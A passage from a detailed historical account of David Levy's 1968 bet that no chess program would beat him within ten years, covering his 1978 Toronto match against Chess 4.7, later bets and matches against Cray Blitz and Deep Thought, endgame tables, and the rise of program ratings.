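A few weeks later in Pittsburgh, Levy played alone in a quiet room at a computer terminal connected by telephone to the machine in Minneapolis. Berliner explained the game to spectators, who watched on closed-circuit television elsewhere in the building. McCarthy and Papert followed it through a computer message system. After Levy won the first game, he could no longer lose the match, so the second game was unnecessary.

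His match against Kaissa in December ended the same way. He had forgotten it by 2005, but Newborn, who worked at McGill University in Montreal, believed that Levy had played Kaissa there, and the published record confirms that the match took place.

Levy remembered going to MIT to play Mac Hack, but he thought he had won the first game and skipped the second. Ginger_GM likewise writes that the computer's side gave up the second game in all three matches. The published result is 2–0, with both games played. Levy may have confused this match with the one in Pittsburgh, which he had just described to Newborn in almost the same words.

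He was also inconsistent about his first game against a program. In 1979 he told *Omni* that the first one he remembered was against an early version of the Northwestern program, and that he had no trouble with it. In his 2005 account, however, he had beaten Kotok's program before the bet. Levy won in every version, so none of these discrepancies affects the bet.

### Blitz and exhibition games as evidence

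Blitz and exhibition results made the program look closer to Levy than it was in slow chess. In its blitz games the human had five minutes for the whole game, while the program averaged five seconds a move, about a sixteenth of the 80 seconds it usually took in tournaments. With 38 legal moves in a typical position and good move ordering, each extra ply takes about six times as much work, so the program's search was only about one and a half ply shallower. The faster pace hurt the human much more, because Levy's method depended on checking every move for short tricks and five minutes a game left him little time to do that.

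The ratings fit this explanation. Wall gives Chess 4.5 a blitz performance rating of 2300, about 230 points above its slow-play rating at the time. Frey also thought full-width programs probably did better against humans at speed chess than at tournament chess. In September 1977 Chess 4.6 beat Michael Stean, a grandmaster rated 2485, in a blitz game in London, with Levy moving the pieces for it. Stean called the computer a genius during the game. Chess 4.6 was still far below grandmaster strength at slow time limits.

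Four games are also a small sample. A player with a one-in-four chance of winning each blitz game against Levy would still win at least two out of four about a quarter of the time.

Simultaneous exhibitions also handicap the human. In May 1978 Chess 4.6 beat Walter Browne, the US champion, while he was playing 43 other opponents. The program had longer than usual for each move, because it could calculate while Browne went round the other boards. Browne had still expected to win. Frey thought the program played the last part of the game well, although observers, including Levy, considered endgames a particular weakness of programs. The game showed that the program could punish a strong player's mistakes, which was a real danger to Levy in a match of several games, but not how often it would beat a master who was giving it his full attention.

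His slow games against single opponents were closer to the conditions of the deciding match, and he won all four. But three were against weaker programs, and he had played the Northwestern program this way only once, more than a year before Toronto. In July 1978 Slate was writing a new version, Chess 5.0, which he hoped to run against Levy on a Cray-1, one of the most powerful computers of the time. Levy instead faced Chess 4.7, a revision of the program he had beaten in Pittsburgh.

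## The deciding match in Toronto, 1978

Levy and Chess 4.7 played their match between 26 August and 4 September 1978 at the Canadian National Exhibition, a large annual fair in Toronto. Levy had found the sponsor himself. He told the Computer History Museum that the exhibition put up money to promote the match, and that both he and the programmers received a fee. J. R. Douglas, who had helped set up the program's equipment, gave a detailed account from the computer team's perspective in the December 1978 issue of the computer magazine BYTE.

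### The booth and the computer

Levy sat in a soundproof glass booth, wearing a tuxedo, next to three bowling lanes and a fencing display. A young woman sat opposite him, although he had expected Slate or Atkin to sit there and make the program's moves. She smiled at him throughout, and he had to shield his eyes with his hands when he wanted to think. He thought she was a deliberate distraction, but the two sides were on good terms. Levy, Slate and the staff of Control Data, the computer's manufacturer, stayed at the same hotel and ate together. At night they went to Yonge Street to play chess on upturned milk crates with Josef Smolij, a local speed-chess player who charged 50 cents a lesson.

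Chess 4.7 ran on a Control Data Cyber 176 in Arden Hills, near Minneapolis. Douglas and his colleague David Cahlander spent most of a week taking electronic chessboards across the border and testing the telephone connection. According to the later edition of Frey's book, the program examined an average of 3,600 positions a second on this type of computer. At that rate, it could examine about 430,000 positions in two minutes, roughly its average time per move in Pittsburgh. The games were slow, and Levy once spent nine and a half minutes on a move.

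That was enough for a search of about six ply. With 38 legal moves in every position and perfect move ordering, alpha-beta has to score about 110,000 end positions at six ply, 2.1 million at seven and 4.2 million at eight. A game that Chess 4.7 played in December 1978 fits this estimate. The program chose one move after a six-ply search. It then spent almost 15 minutes on the next move, enough time to score about 3.2 million positions, but could not complete an eight-ply search. Beyond these depths it followed only captures and some checks.

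In the *Omni* interview excerpted by Afflictor, Levy said the top programs might look at as many as two million positions for each move, and a chess master at perhaps fifty. Chess 4.7 would have needed more than nine minutes to examine two million positions, so Levy's figure applies only to its longest calculations.

The match was to last six games, and Levy needed three points to win the bet. Most of the experts in Toronto expected him to get them in the first three games. Levy was a little more cautious. After the program's tournament wins in 1976 and 1977, he had begun to think that the match "would not be a formality but could be just a bit of work."

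| Game | White | Result | Match score, Levy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Levy | Draw | ½–½ |
| 2 | Chess 4.7 | Levy won | 1½–½ |
| 3 | Levy | Levy won | 2½–½ |
| 4 | Chess 4.7 | Chess 4.7 won | 2½–1½ |
| 5 | Levy | Levy won | 3½–1½ |

### Game 1: a knight sacrifice

Levy began by arranging his pieces behind his pawns and letting the program take the centre. By move nine he had retreated a knight to the back row. He later said he had taken his waiting strategy too far, and that the game was "almost a disaster".

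On move 11 the program moved a knight close to Levy's king. The computer's operators did not think the program had a definite plan for it. Levy thought for nine and a half minutes, then attacked the knight with a pawn. But the program could now calculate during its opponent's turn, and while Levy was thinking it had found a better move than retreating. The knight took a pawn on e3, in the middle of Levy's position, where another pawn could capture it.

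Levy took the knight. The program brought out its queen and captured a second pawn with check, and Levy blocked the check with a rook. The program's bishop then joined the attack on the rook, which could not move off the line because it was shielding the king. The queen captured the rook on the ninth ply of the combination, counting the sacrifice as the first. Nine plies was near the limit of the program's search depth, even with the extra minutes. The bishop move was neither a capture nor a check, so a short search of forcing moves would have missed it.

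After the exchanges that followed, the program had a rook and two pawns for a bishop and a knight, which is seven points against six by Shannon's values. Levy's king was also exposed. Levy said he would have resigned at once if a human master had played this sacrifice against him. He continued because he expected to outplay the program in the endgame.

Levy's position got worse at first. The moves on the Chessprogramming wiki show that after 33 moves each side had a rook and one minor piece, but the program had six pawns and Levy had three. The chess columnist Harding (2003) mistakenly writes in *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?* that the program was a piece ahead in this endgame, though its three extra pawns were worth about as much as a piece.

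The program then lost this advantage. Levy's rook captured three of its pawns while one of his own pawns advanced to within two squares of promotion, which kept the program's pieces busy. Another of his pawns became a queen, and the program had to give up its last rook for it. That left Levy with a king and bishop against a king and two pawns. He could hold back the pawns but could not force checkmate with only a bishop, so the game was a draw.

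*BYTE* printed the moves without saying who had played which side and invited readers to guess. This adapted Alan Turing's test, in which a person exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. The computer had made the sacrifices while Levy waited passively, so readers who expected the reverse would have guessed wrong.

### Games 2 and 3: the same exchange of knights

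In the second game Levy played the Sicilian Defence, as he had in Pittsburgh. On move eight the program again made the knight exchange he wanted, which opened a file for his rook. The program then had to defend a pawn on that file, and it spent three moves moving a knight to the edge of the board and back to the first row.

Meanwhile, the program never castled to bring its king to safety, as players normally do in the opening. On move 19 its queen captured a pawn while its king was still in the centre. Levy exchanged the minor pieces left near the king, gave check with his queen and brought both rooks into the attack. Material was still equal after White's 33rd move, but Levy then threatened mate, and the program gave up its queen for a rook to prevent it. Levy won four moves later.

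Slate and Atkin had increased the weight of king safety in the evaluation function the year before. On move 19 the program evidently still scored the pawn higher than its king's safety, probably because the serious damage came well beyond its search depth.

The booth then stood empty for six days while masters played exhibition games against spectators around it. Play resumed on 2 September with Levy leading 1½–½.

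Levy had White in the third game and chose the English Opening, which he could play as a Sicilian with the colours reversed. Because White moves first, this gave him his favourite opening with an extra move. He told Newborn that in one of the Toronto games he used this setup to aim for a type of endgame he knew favoured his side, and that he "pushed the program off the board." He did not say which game, but the third fits his description well.

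On move five the program exchanged knights again, and Levy again got an isolated pawn at the edge and an open file beside it. On move 12 it pushed a pawn on that file to a square where he could attack it. He put his queen and a rook on the file, exchanged queens, and lined up both rooks there. After he cleared a path for one of his central pawns, it advanced from the fourth row to the seventh in three moves. The program could not stop the pawn from promoting without losing a rook, and Levy won on move 42.

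These two wins support Levy's view that long-range play was the way to beat programs, but he also knew this program very well. Almost a year and a half after Pittsburgh, it was still making the kind of exchange he had exploited there. A master who had studied programs in general, but not this one, might have had more trouble.

### Game 4: the Latvian Gambit

Levy now needed only half a point from three games, and he decided to take a risk. A few hours before the fourth game, while playing chess with Smolij on a milk crate, he chose the Latvian Gambit, also known as the Greco Counter Gambit. In this opening Black offers a pawn on the second move and weakens his king's position in the hope of a quick attack. Smolij taught it as the "Smash-Crash" Gambit, and Levy called it "a really unsound opening".

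Levy wanted to see what would happen if he played sharp, tactical chess against the program, and he was confident that he could return to his usual method afterwards. The experiment was fairly safe, because he would lose the match only if he lost all three remaining games. Even if his chance of losing each game was one in three, his chance of losing all three was one in 27.

The program took the pawn and kept it. The players exchanged queens on move eight, and Levy had to recapture with his king, so he could no longer castle. From move 22 he got some attacking chances by bringing both rooks down the file at the edge of the board, near the program's king. Douglas thought the defence was not at all obvious. One tempting rook check would have failed because the program could have blocked it by retreating a bishop. The program survived and exchanged off one of Levy's bishops, which left him with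 too few pieces to continue the attack.

The program's rook then captured three pawns. On move 47 Levy attacked this rook with his king while his own rook and bishop were attacking the program's bishop. The masters watching, who included Canadian Bruce Amos and 14-year-old Joel Benjamin, were sure the program would lose material, but they had missed a move. The program moved its bishop to safety with check, and after Levy's king moved away, the bishop protected the rook. The program then advanced its last three pawns together, and Levy resigned after its 56th move. Smolij complained that his gambit was meant for use against people, not machines.

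With the queens gone early, the program won this game mostly by defending well and then using its extra pawns in a long endgame. It had failed to use a similar advantage in the first game. Levy remembered the game as a tactical one in which the program "just killed" him, though it was sharp only at times. The win showed that the program could beat an International Master who gave it a pawn at the start.

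Chess 4.7 was still unreliable in complicated positions. Three months later it lost to Belle, a computer that Bell Laboratories had built specially for chess, in the game with the unfinished eight-ply search. Berliner judged that the move it had spent almost 15 minutes on turned a sure win into a sure loss. Levy's experiment therefore went badly partly because of how he played, and another sharp game might have ended differently.

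### Game 5: the end of the match

In the fifth game Levy went back to the English Opening and to quiet moves. The program brought its queen out on move 10 and moved it seven times by move 20, often because Levy was attacking it. These queen moves gave him time to push a pawn up the edge of the board. On move 34 he exchanged this pawn, which opened the file for his rook, and two moves later the rook was deep in the program's position.

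Levy finished with a small combination. On move 40 he gave check with his queen on a square where the program's bishop could take it. When the bishop captured the queen, it unblocked Levy's rook, which took the program's queen. After a few more exchanges Levy was a bishop ahead, and he won on move 43. He now had 3½ points, enough to win the match, so the sixth game was not played.

### Errors in later accounts

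Levy, Douglas and Harding all give the final score as 3½–1½ and place the draw in the first game, and the moves of the five games confirm this. Some later accounts give the score as 4½–1½, which would require a sixth game. Others put the draw in the second game.

Levy completed his win against Chess 4.7 in September 1978. The Computer History Museum's page on the bet names the program correctly, but its catalogue entry for a photograph that Levy gave to the museum says he beat Chess 4.6 in August. Afflictor puts the win in 1979, the year of the interview.

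In *BYTE*, Douglas made a more important mistake when he wrote that the original dispute was about the world championship. Friedel gave the same account in 2017, but it was evidently already circulating soon after the match.

Douglas also called the fourth game the first win ever for a chess machine at master level. This seems right for slow, one-to-one games, because the Northwestern program's earlier wins against players of that strength came in blitz or a simultaneous exhibition. Levy had already played two matches against computers in 1977, so Harding is wrong to call Toronto the first match between a master and a computer.

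The fourth game also came after the end of August, Levy's deadline for the bet. Even if the researchers had argued that a single win was enough, he could have replied that this one was a few days late. Without the six-day break in the schedule, the game might have been played before the deadline.

### What five games can show about strength

Levy scored 3½ points out of five, or 70%. The rating formula can be turned round to find the difference in strength that would produce this score on average:

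D = 400 × log₁₀(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 147 points.

This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only five games. Levy had three wins (1 point each), a draw (½) and a loss (0). The standard deviation of these results, a measure of their spread around the average, is about 0.45. Dividing it by the square root of five gives a standard error of 0.2, the typical error in an average of five such results. One standard error either side of 0.70 gives a range from 0.50, which would make Levy and the program equally strong, to 0.90, which would make Levy 382 points stronger. Using two standard errors, which is more cautious and more common, lowers the bottom of the range to 0.30, which would make Levy 147 points weaker. The top of the range is then above a perfect score, so the match sets no upper limit on Levy's advantage.

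A change in one game would also have altered the estimate a great deal.

| Possible match | Levy's score | Implied rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| Levy loses an extra sixth game, 3½–2½ | 58% | 58 |
| The program wins game 1, the rest unchanged, 3–2 | 60% | 70 |
| The actual match, 3½–1½ | 70% | 147 |
| Levy wins an extra sixth game, 4½–1½ | 75% | 191 |
| Levy wins game 4 and the match ends, 3½–½ | 87.5% | 338 |

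Levy preferred the last of these as a guide. Newborn suggested that the program had been 150 to 200 points weaker, but Levy put the difference at 200 or more, saying he could probably have won 3½–½ by taking no risks in the fourth game. A player with a 200-point advantage should score 3.8 points in five games on average, so the actual result fits Levy's estimate well, though it would also fit many others. If the fourth game is excused as an experiment, the first should count against Levy, because he had a losing position in it while using his normal method.

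The program did better than the players' ratings before the match predicted. *BYTE* gives the program a US rating of 2030 after 31 tournament games, and Levy put his own strength at about 2510 on the US scale. With a 480-point advantage, he should have scored about 4.7 points in five games, and he would score 3½ or less in only about one match in 30.

Several things besides luck could explain this. The program's rating was based on only 31 games and could easily have been wrong by 50 points or more, and Levy's US rating was a rough conversion from his international one. He was also short of practice. Harding describes him as relatively inactive, and he gave up competitive play against people that year. The gambit probably mattered more than any of these, because a rating predicts how well someone will do with their normal style of play, which Levy had deliberately abandoned.

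Levy won all three games in which his long-range strategy went as planned, drew the one in which he overdid it, and lost the one in which he gave it up. This fits his explanation of the match, but three wins are not much evidence. Ignoring draws, a player has about a one in eight chance of winning any three given games against an equally strong opponent. The program's 31 tournament games are better evidence of its general strength than the five in Toronto, though its tournament opponents were weaker than Levy and lacked his experience with computers.

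### Levy's view after the match

Levy thought the program could beat him if he made a stupid mistake or took big risks, but had no chance if he was careful. In the *Omni* interview, published the year after the match, the interviewer asked him about the statistician I. J. Good's suggestion that a computer could one day be world champion. Levy replied that ten years earlier he would have called this nonsense, but he was now "absolutely sure" it would happen. He had come to agree with the researchers that programs would overtake him, though he had been right that they would not do so within ten years.

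Levy's opinion of chess programs had been improving for some time. At the 1974 world computer championship in Stockholm, he was commenting on a game in which an American program could sacrifice a piece for a better position, with no immediate gain in material. He told the audience that he would be very surprised if the program made the sacrifice, but it did. He called this the first really significant jump he had seen in computer chess.

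But he expected programs to reach the top by calculation rather than by learning to judge positions as people do. He thought that within a decade computers might be a hundred thousand or a million times faster, and that many of them working together would defeat the best players. He said this would be a pity. Like McCarthy, he would have preferred a champion program that examined a few moves intelligently, because that would have been a real advance in artificial intelligence.

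## Levy's later matches and bets, 1979 to 1989

Levy kept playing against programs for eleven years after Toronto and kept betting on what they could not do. Two of his bets, made before the Toronto match, concerned the same type of endgame.

| Date | Opponent | Stake | Result for Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | The authors of CHAOS, on a rook endgame | $100 | Won |
| 1977–78 | Vladimir Arlazarov, on the same endgame | A case of Scotch against a case of vodka | Lost |
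| February 1979 | Chess 4.8, one televised game | None known | Draw |
| 1979–84 | Dan McCracken, on Levy's own play | $1,000 | Won |
| April 1984 | Cray Blitz, four games | The McCracken bet | Won 4–0 |
| December 1989 | Deep Thought, four games | A $5,000 prize for the programmers | Lost 0–4 |

### A televised draw in Hamburg

On 7 February 1979 Levy played one game for the German television station ZDF against Chess 4.8, a later version of the program he had beaten in Toronto. Friedel made the documentary, and he and his colleagues connected a Hamburg studio by satellite to the Cyber 176 computer in Minneapolis. A sensor board registered Levy's moves, and an industrial robot arm played the program's moves.

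Levy opened with the King's Gambit, in which White offers a pawn on the second move to get a quick attack. He then chose a rare line that gives up a knight, because he feared the program would be better prepared than he was for the usual moves. On move 9 he let the program take a rook. Two moves later he thought for almost 20 minutes before castling. The program examined nearly four million positions during that time and replied at once. On move 17 Levy overlooked a queen check. The program scored its advantage at 5.17 pawns, and Levy considered himself hopelessly lost.

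A gap in the program's search let Levy back into the game. On move 27 the program moved its queen to an exposed square, after a main search that looked ahead only as far as its own 29th move. Levy's 30th was a quiet rook move that pinned the queen against the king. Beyond the main search the program examined only captures and checks, so it did not consider the rook move until it was too late to save the queen.

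Soon afterwards the line to the computer failed, and the operator, David Cahlander, had to enter the position and settings again. He mistakenly rated the program 200 points above Levy. The program had a "contempt" setting that made it avoid draws against weaker opponents, so on move 34 it turned down a draw by repetition and lost a pawn. Levy was now winning, but the game was taking too long for television. On move 52 he and Cahlander agreed to finish it with 15 minutes each, and at that speed Levy missed a winning queen sacrifice.

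The program then gave up its rook for his last pawn. This left a queen against a single pawn one square from promotion, which is normally a win for the queen. But the pawn was on a bishop's file, where the defender can move the king into the corner. If the queen then takes the pawn, the king has no legal move and the game is drawn by stalemate. The program did not include this rule and scored its position as nine pawns behind, but a short search found the drawing moves. The Chessprogramming wiki records a draw by repetition after 89 moves.

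The result is weak evidence of which player was stronger, because a setting was wrong and the last 37 moves were played as blitz. But sharp play had given Levy a lost position against the Northwestern program for the second time, the first being the gambit in Toronto.

Levy also beat Slate and the program when they played as a team in Detroit. In 2005, he and Newborn could not date the game exactly. Levy told the Computer History Museum that he had won quite easily. He guessed that two players of about master strength would gain perhaps 100 rating points by working together, so Slate and the program were probably still weaker than he was.

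### Two bets on a rook endgame

The drawing moves in Hamburg needed only a short search. Rook endgames are harder because a win can take dozens of moves. Levy bet twice that programs could not master the endgame of king, rook and pawn against king and rook. It comes up often, and the side with the pawn wins some positions and only draws others.

Levy made the first bet in 1974, at the US computer championship in San Diego. By his own account, reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki, he told the programmers of CHAOS that they could not, within a year, get a computer to play this endgame correctly for both sides. The program would have to win with the pawn whenever a win existed, and draw without it whenever a draw existed. The programmers doubted this and bet him $100. At the next year's tournament they paid, and conceded that the problem had been too hard for them even to start.

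Levy, "being rather greedy", as he put it, made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov of the Kaissa team at the 1977 world computer championship in Toronto. The arbiter was Yuri Averbakh, a Soviet grandmaster and endgame expert. About a year later Levy heard that he owed Arlazarov a case of Scotch.

Levy had probably bet against a project that was already well advanced. In August 1977, the month of the championship, a Soviet journal published a computer analysis of a rook endgame. One of its five authors, Aaron Futer, later wrote up the work with Arlazarov. The CHAOS team had not begun its own project when it made its bet, so Levy's first win was poor evidence that the problem was too hard.

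Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who later built the chess machine Belle, had heard Levy talking about the endgame in the bar in San Diego. He went to his room and worked out the numbers, and the next day he told Levy that a computer could solve it by making a table of every position and looking up what to do. Levy objected that this would take too many ply. Thompson replied that the method was "ply independent", but Levy dismissed the idea, and Thompson went home and worked on endgames for about ten years. Thompson recalled Levy saying that computers would never play this endgame, but Levy's own account limits the claim to a year. Thompson was speaking some thirty years later and may have remembered a stronger claim than Levy made.

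Levy's objection was correct for an ordinary search. Suppose a win takes 30 moves by each side, or 60 ply, and there are 15 legal moves in each position. Even with perfect move ordering, an alpha-beta search would have to score 2 × 15^30 end positions, or about 4 × 10^35, which is more than any computer could score.

But this huge tree contains the same positions over and over again, because the players can reach each one by many routes. The number of different positions is much smaller. There are 64 squares for each king and each rook, 48 for the pawn, and two possibilities for whose move it is:

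64^4 × 48 × 2 ≈ 1.6 billion.

Many of these are impossible, for example because two pieces share a square. The left and right sides of the board are also mirror images, which halves the number again.

To solve the endgame, the computer starts with positions whose results are already known. Some are checkmates. In others, a capture or a promotion has just produced a different endgame, which the programmers must solve beforehand. The computer then works backwards through the table by applying two rules:

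- A position is won if the side to move has at least one move to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- A position is lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.

A short chain shows how the results spread.

| Position | Side to move | What the computer finds | Result for the side to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Black | Black is checkmated | Lost |
| Q | White | One move leads to P | Won in 1 ply |
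| R | Black | Both legal moves lead to positions like Q | Lost in 2 ply |
| S | White | One move leads to R | Won in 3 ply |

The computer goes through the table again and again, each time using the results it has just added. When a pass adds nothing new, the positions that still have no result are draws, since neither side can force a win from them.

Each pass searches only one ply ahead, so finding a 60-ply win takes about 60 passes and requires checking at most some 100 billion table entries. The work grows in proportion to the length of the win, while in a forward search every extra ply multiplies it. Once the table is complete, a program only has to look up the positions after each of its legal moves, which takes the same time however far away the win is.

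Levy assumed that a program would search forwards from the position on the board, as all the programs he knew did. He had built his whole playing style on the weakness of their limited depth, but that was a limit of the method and not of computers. The table method still couldn't help a program against him in a closed middlegame, because each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by up to 64, and a full board is far beyond any table.

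### The McCracken bet and Cray Blitz

In 1979 Dan McCracken, a computer scientist known for his books on FORTRAN programming, told Levy that he surely wouldn't make his 1968 bet again now. Levy said he thought he could stay ahead of the programs for another five years, and they bet $1,000 on it. Jeff Sahaida, an archivist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, writes that Levy declined to extend the bet for another ten years because he had seen how programs were improving.

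The deciding match took place in April 1984, alongside a computer chess conference at Brunel University in west London. Levy's opponent was Cray Blitz, the world computer champion, which ran on a Cray X-MP supercomputer in Minnesota. It was stronger than the program he had faced in Toronto. Levy (1984) wrote in *The intelligent gamer* that both Cray Blitz and Belle had beaten players rated over 2300 in tournament games.

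Levy had given up competitive chess against people in 1978, so he trained seriously for this match with his friend Danny Kopec, another International Master. They played many fast games to sharpen his tactics and developed his "do-nothing" strategy further.

Levy beat Cray Blitz 4–0, but he recalled in 2005 that the program may have forfeited one of the games because of a hardware problem. Chessprogramming wiki's *Advances in Computer Chess 4* reports that it lost the second and third games through hardware failures. Sahaida writes the same in very similar words, so the two accounts probably share a source. Neither explains whether the program forfeited before play began or broke down during a game.

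Relaying the moves also caused difficulties for the program. Albert Gower sat at the board and sent Levy's moves by terminal to Robert Hyatt in another room. Hyatt read them over the telephone to Harry Nelson, who was operating the program, and the replies came back the same way. This used up about a minute per move and caused some errors that the players had to correct. The delay probably mattered little, because cutting the program's time for a move from three minutes to two would have made its search less than a quarter of a ply shallower.

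Two sound wins are weak evidence, because a player facing an equal opponent would win both games a quarter of the time, ignoring draws. Hyatt's opinion is more useful, because he had reason to blame the equipment but wrote that he didn't think his team could have won even without the technical problems.

Levy counted the bet as won. As in 1978, he may have overrun the deadline. He thought he had made the five-year bet fairly early in 1979, in which case it would have expired before April 1984.

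### The Omni prize and the case for doing nothing

After this match Levy did not want to bet again, because he could see that programs were making serious progress. He also thought it would be unfair to the programmers to take away a target they had been aiming at for years. He therefore offered $1,000 to the first team whose program won a match against him, and persuaded *Omni* magazine to add $4,000. The offer was to stand for as long as he lived.

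Levy could lose his $1,000 but could not win anything, so the prize was not a bet. In 1968 and 1979 he had risked money on his own success. His offer shows that he wanted to remain the opponent programmers aimed to beat, but it is not evidence that he still expected to win.

Levy recalled no serious challengers until a group at Carnegie-Mellon University built ChipTest and its successor, Deep Thought. Michie put Deep Thought's speed at more than 700,000 positions a second, about 200 times that of Chess 4.7. If each extra ply takes six times as much work, that speedup allows roughly three more ply of full-width search.

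Michie nevertheless argued in early 1989 that Levy's style might still work. He wrote, in the paper that Keene quoted that March, that even the fastest programs might remain vulnerable to "computer-hostile modes of play", and cited Dominic Lawson's 30-minute game against Deep Thought as evidence. Keene (1989), in *Deep thoughts*, reported that Lawson, deputy editor of *The Spectator*, came very close to winning but then made a series of tactical errors with only minutes left.

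A New Zealand newspaper column of February 1989, *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, also advised that even moderately strong players could give strong computers a difficult game by doing nothing and doing it well. Better evidence for this approach came in October, when the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat Deep Thought. Keene reported in *Deep end* that Kasparov had studied the computer's earlier games beforehand and found that it was vulnerable to slow strategic pressure and played unfamiliar openings badly.

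Lawson's game supports only part of Michie's argument. It showed that a player well below Levy's strength could get a good position against Deep Thought, but not that he could win from it. The game is also hard to interpret because the short time limit caused Lawson's collapse but gave the program less time to search.

By then Michie had telephoned Levy to propose a match in London, a call Levy described as "inevitable." Michie had once bet against Levy but now thought that Levy's method might hold up, but Levy remembered predicting that he would lose 4–0.

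### London, December 1989

Levy played Deep Thought at the British Computer Society. Peter Jansen of the Deep Thought team sat opposite him and made the computer's moves, which came by telephone from Pittsburgh. The match, called the Infolink Challenge, raised money for the Royal London Society for the Blind, according to The Spectator (1989).

Kopec came to London to help Levy prepare again, and Jansen later told Levy that the programmers had added 30 new terms to the evaluation function before the match. Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* quotes Jansen as saying that professional bookmakers took bets on the match and each game, with the odds strongly in favour of the human. But Jansen wrote within days of the match that Levy said he had fully expected to lose. Levy's story that he had predicted the exact score comes from 2005.

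| Game | Levy's colour | Length in moves | How Levy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 36 | A queen check won his rook |
| 2 | Black | 42 | The program trapped his king in an endgame |
| 3 | White | 22 | He gave up a bishop in the opening |
| 4 | Black | 34 | The program trapped a knight |

The players probably played one game a day from 11 to 14 December. The wiki dates the first two games to the 12th and the last two to the 13th, but Jansen dated the second game to the 12th and the third to the 13th, and wrote that Levy seemed more nervous in the third than on "the two previous days". Chess for All Ages (2015) lists a newsgroup message from 14 December about the fourth game.

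In the first game Deep Thought advanced three pawns and then castled on that side, leaving its king less protected. Levy thought he had a very good position. But after a series of exchanges in the centre he was a pawn behind and could no longer castle, and one of his rooks never left its corner. When his queen left the first rank on move 28, Deep Thought's queen took a pawn, gave check on that rank and captured the rook. The sequence was five ply long, well within the depth to which Levy had trained himself to check for tricks, though he may not have had a good alternative by then.

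The second game was closer to what Levy wanted. In notes posted to a newsgroup that month, Peter Jansen reported that the grandmasters watching praised Deep Thought's opening but thought it should then have attacked Levy's king. Instead, Deep Thought moved its queen to the other side of the board, and Levy almost trapped the queen there. The players exchanged queens on move 23 and the last rooks on move 33, leaving the kind of quiet endgame in which Levy had outplayed earlier programs.

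He lost it quickly. On move 30 he took a knight with his bishop, which let White establish a pawn near his king. The commentators preferred a king move, though according to Deep Thought's own analysis, the capture was forced. Levy played moves 30 to 37 in two minutes, and Jansen marked the last two as errors. Levy then spent seven minutes on move 38, so he does not seem to have been desperately short of time.

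By that point Deep Thought had found a forced mate in 12 moves, or 23 ply. It began with a quiet knight retreat, which the grandmaster Jonathan Speelman had also seen from the analysis room. The knight then returned with check, and together with the advanced pawn it left Levy's king without a move. Jansen did not announce the mate, because he expected the program to find a shorter one. Speelman said afterwards that he was depressed that calculation could produce something so beautiful.

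Levy abandoned his quiet style in the third game, as he had in the fourth game in Toronto. On move 6, after 11 minutes' thought, he advanced his king's pawn two squares. Jansen wrote that most commentators thought a one-square advance would have suited Levy better, given his relative tactical weakness. But many of them, including Kopec, would have played the sharper move themselves. A television crew was noisily packing up its equipment while Levy considered the move. He also had a bad cold.

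Two moves later, after another 19 minutes, Levy let the program take a bishop so he could attack its king. He got two pawns for the bishop, and Deep Thought still scored him only about a pawn behind. Then he made several mistakes, including a knight move on move 17 that Jansen called a hallucination. Levy resigned after the program's 22nd move, which offered a rook he could not take without being mated in four moves.

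In the last game Levy went back to a cautious set-up. On move 20 Deep Thought pushed a pawn, which drove one of his knights to the edge of the board. It chased away his other knight with another pawn, then attacked the first one, which had no safe square. Deep Thought won a knight for a pawn, and Levy resigned on move 34.

Deep Thought's team collected the $5,000. The next year, Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer wrote in the foreword to a book they edited on computer chess that the defeat was more decisive than most people had imagined. Levy was content to have lasted 21 years on a bet he had made for ten.

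He explained the defeat by saying that "the program could just see too much", even when he had a good position. His method required him to check every move for tricks, and the program's deeper search made this much harder. Small changes in accuracy have a large effect over a whole game. A player with a 1% chance of missing something serious on each move has a 67% chance of getting through 40 moves safely. If the chance of a miss rises to 5% per move, the chance of getting through safely falls to 13%.

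Levy was also out of practice, and four games are too few to show how much of the result was due to his rustiness and how much to the program's strength. He believed that Deep Thought was stronger than he had been at his best. Kasparov's win two months earlier suggests that a player could still beat it with slow strategic play, but only if they could also keep up with its tactics.

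## Program ratings from 1967 to 2026 and the lateness of the forecast

The date of Levy's defeat is an imperfect measure of how late the researchers' forecast came true. He played no match against a program between April 1984 and December 1989, so a program may have become strong enough to beat him before the 1989 match. Programs had played in rated human tournaments since 1967, and their ratings help to estimate when one could have beaten him. The ratings also show how fast programs improved.

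### The best program's rating, 1967 to 1997

Most of the programs' ratings were American, while Levy's, about 2360, was international. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Thought, wrote in AIList Digest (1988) that US ratings usually ran 70 to 100 points above international ones. Levy put the gap at 150. The table adds 100 points to Levy's rating, for a US equivalent of about 2460.

| Date | Best program | Rating | Scale | Levy's lead |
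|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack | About 1440 | US | 1,020 |
| About 1974 | Early Chess 4.x | About 1600 | US | 860 |
| April 1978 | Chess 4.6 | 2040 | US | 420 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2203 | US | 257 |
| October 1985 | Hitech | 2233 | US | 227 |
| July 1986 | Hitech | 2359 | US | 101 |
| July 1988 | Hitech | 2405 | US | 55 |
| November 1988 | Deep Thought | 2551 | US | −91 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | About 2700 (estimate) | International | −340 |

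Most of these figures come from *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988), a report on the chess computer that Berliner's group built at Carnegie-Mellon University. Deep Thought's rating comes from the Chessprogramming wiki. Deep Blue never earned a tournament rating, and the 2700 is Carlini's estimate in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (2026).

The figure for 1978 is the most doubtful of the American ones. Chess 4.6 reached 2040 by winning all five games of one tournament, and Berliner later put the program at only about 1900. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) dates its rise above 2000 to 1979. It is similarly unclear which program first reached master level, 2200. Cray Blitz had a rating of 2258 after a perfect score in the 1981 Mississippi championship, but that tournament was also only five games long. Berliner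 treated Belle's 2203 as the record until 1985.

A single rating also hides how much a program's results varied with the strength of its opponents. From August 1987 to July 1988, Hitech won all 15 of its games against players rated below 2200 and scored 14½ out of 21 against masters rated below 2400. Against players in the US top 50, it scored 1 out of 8.

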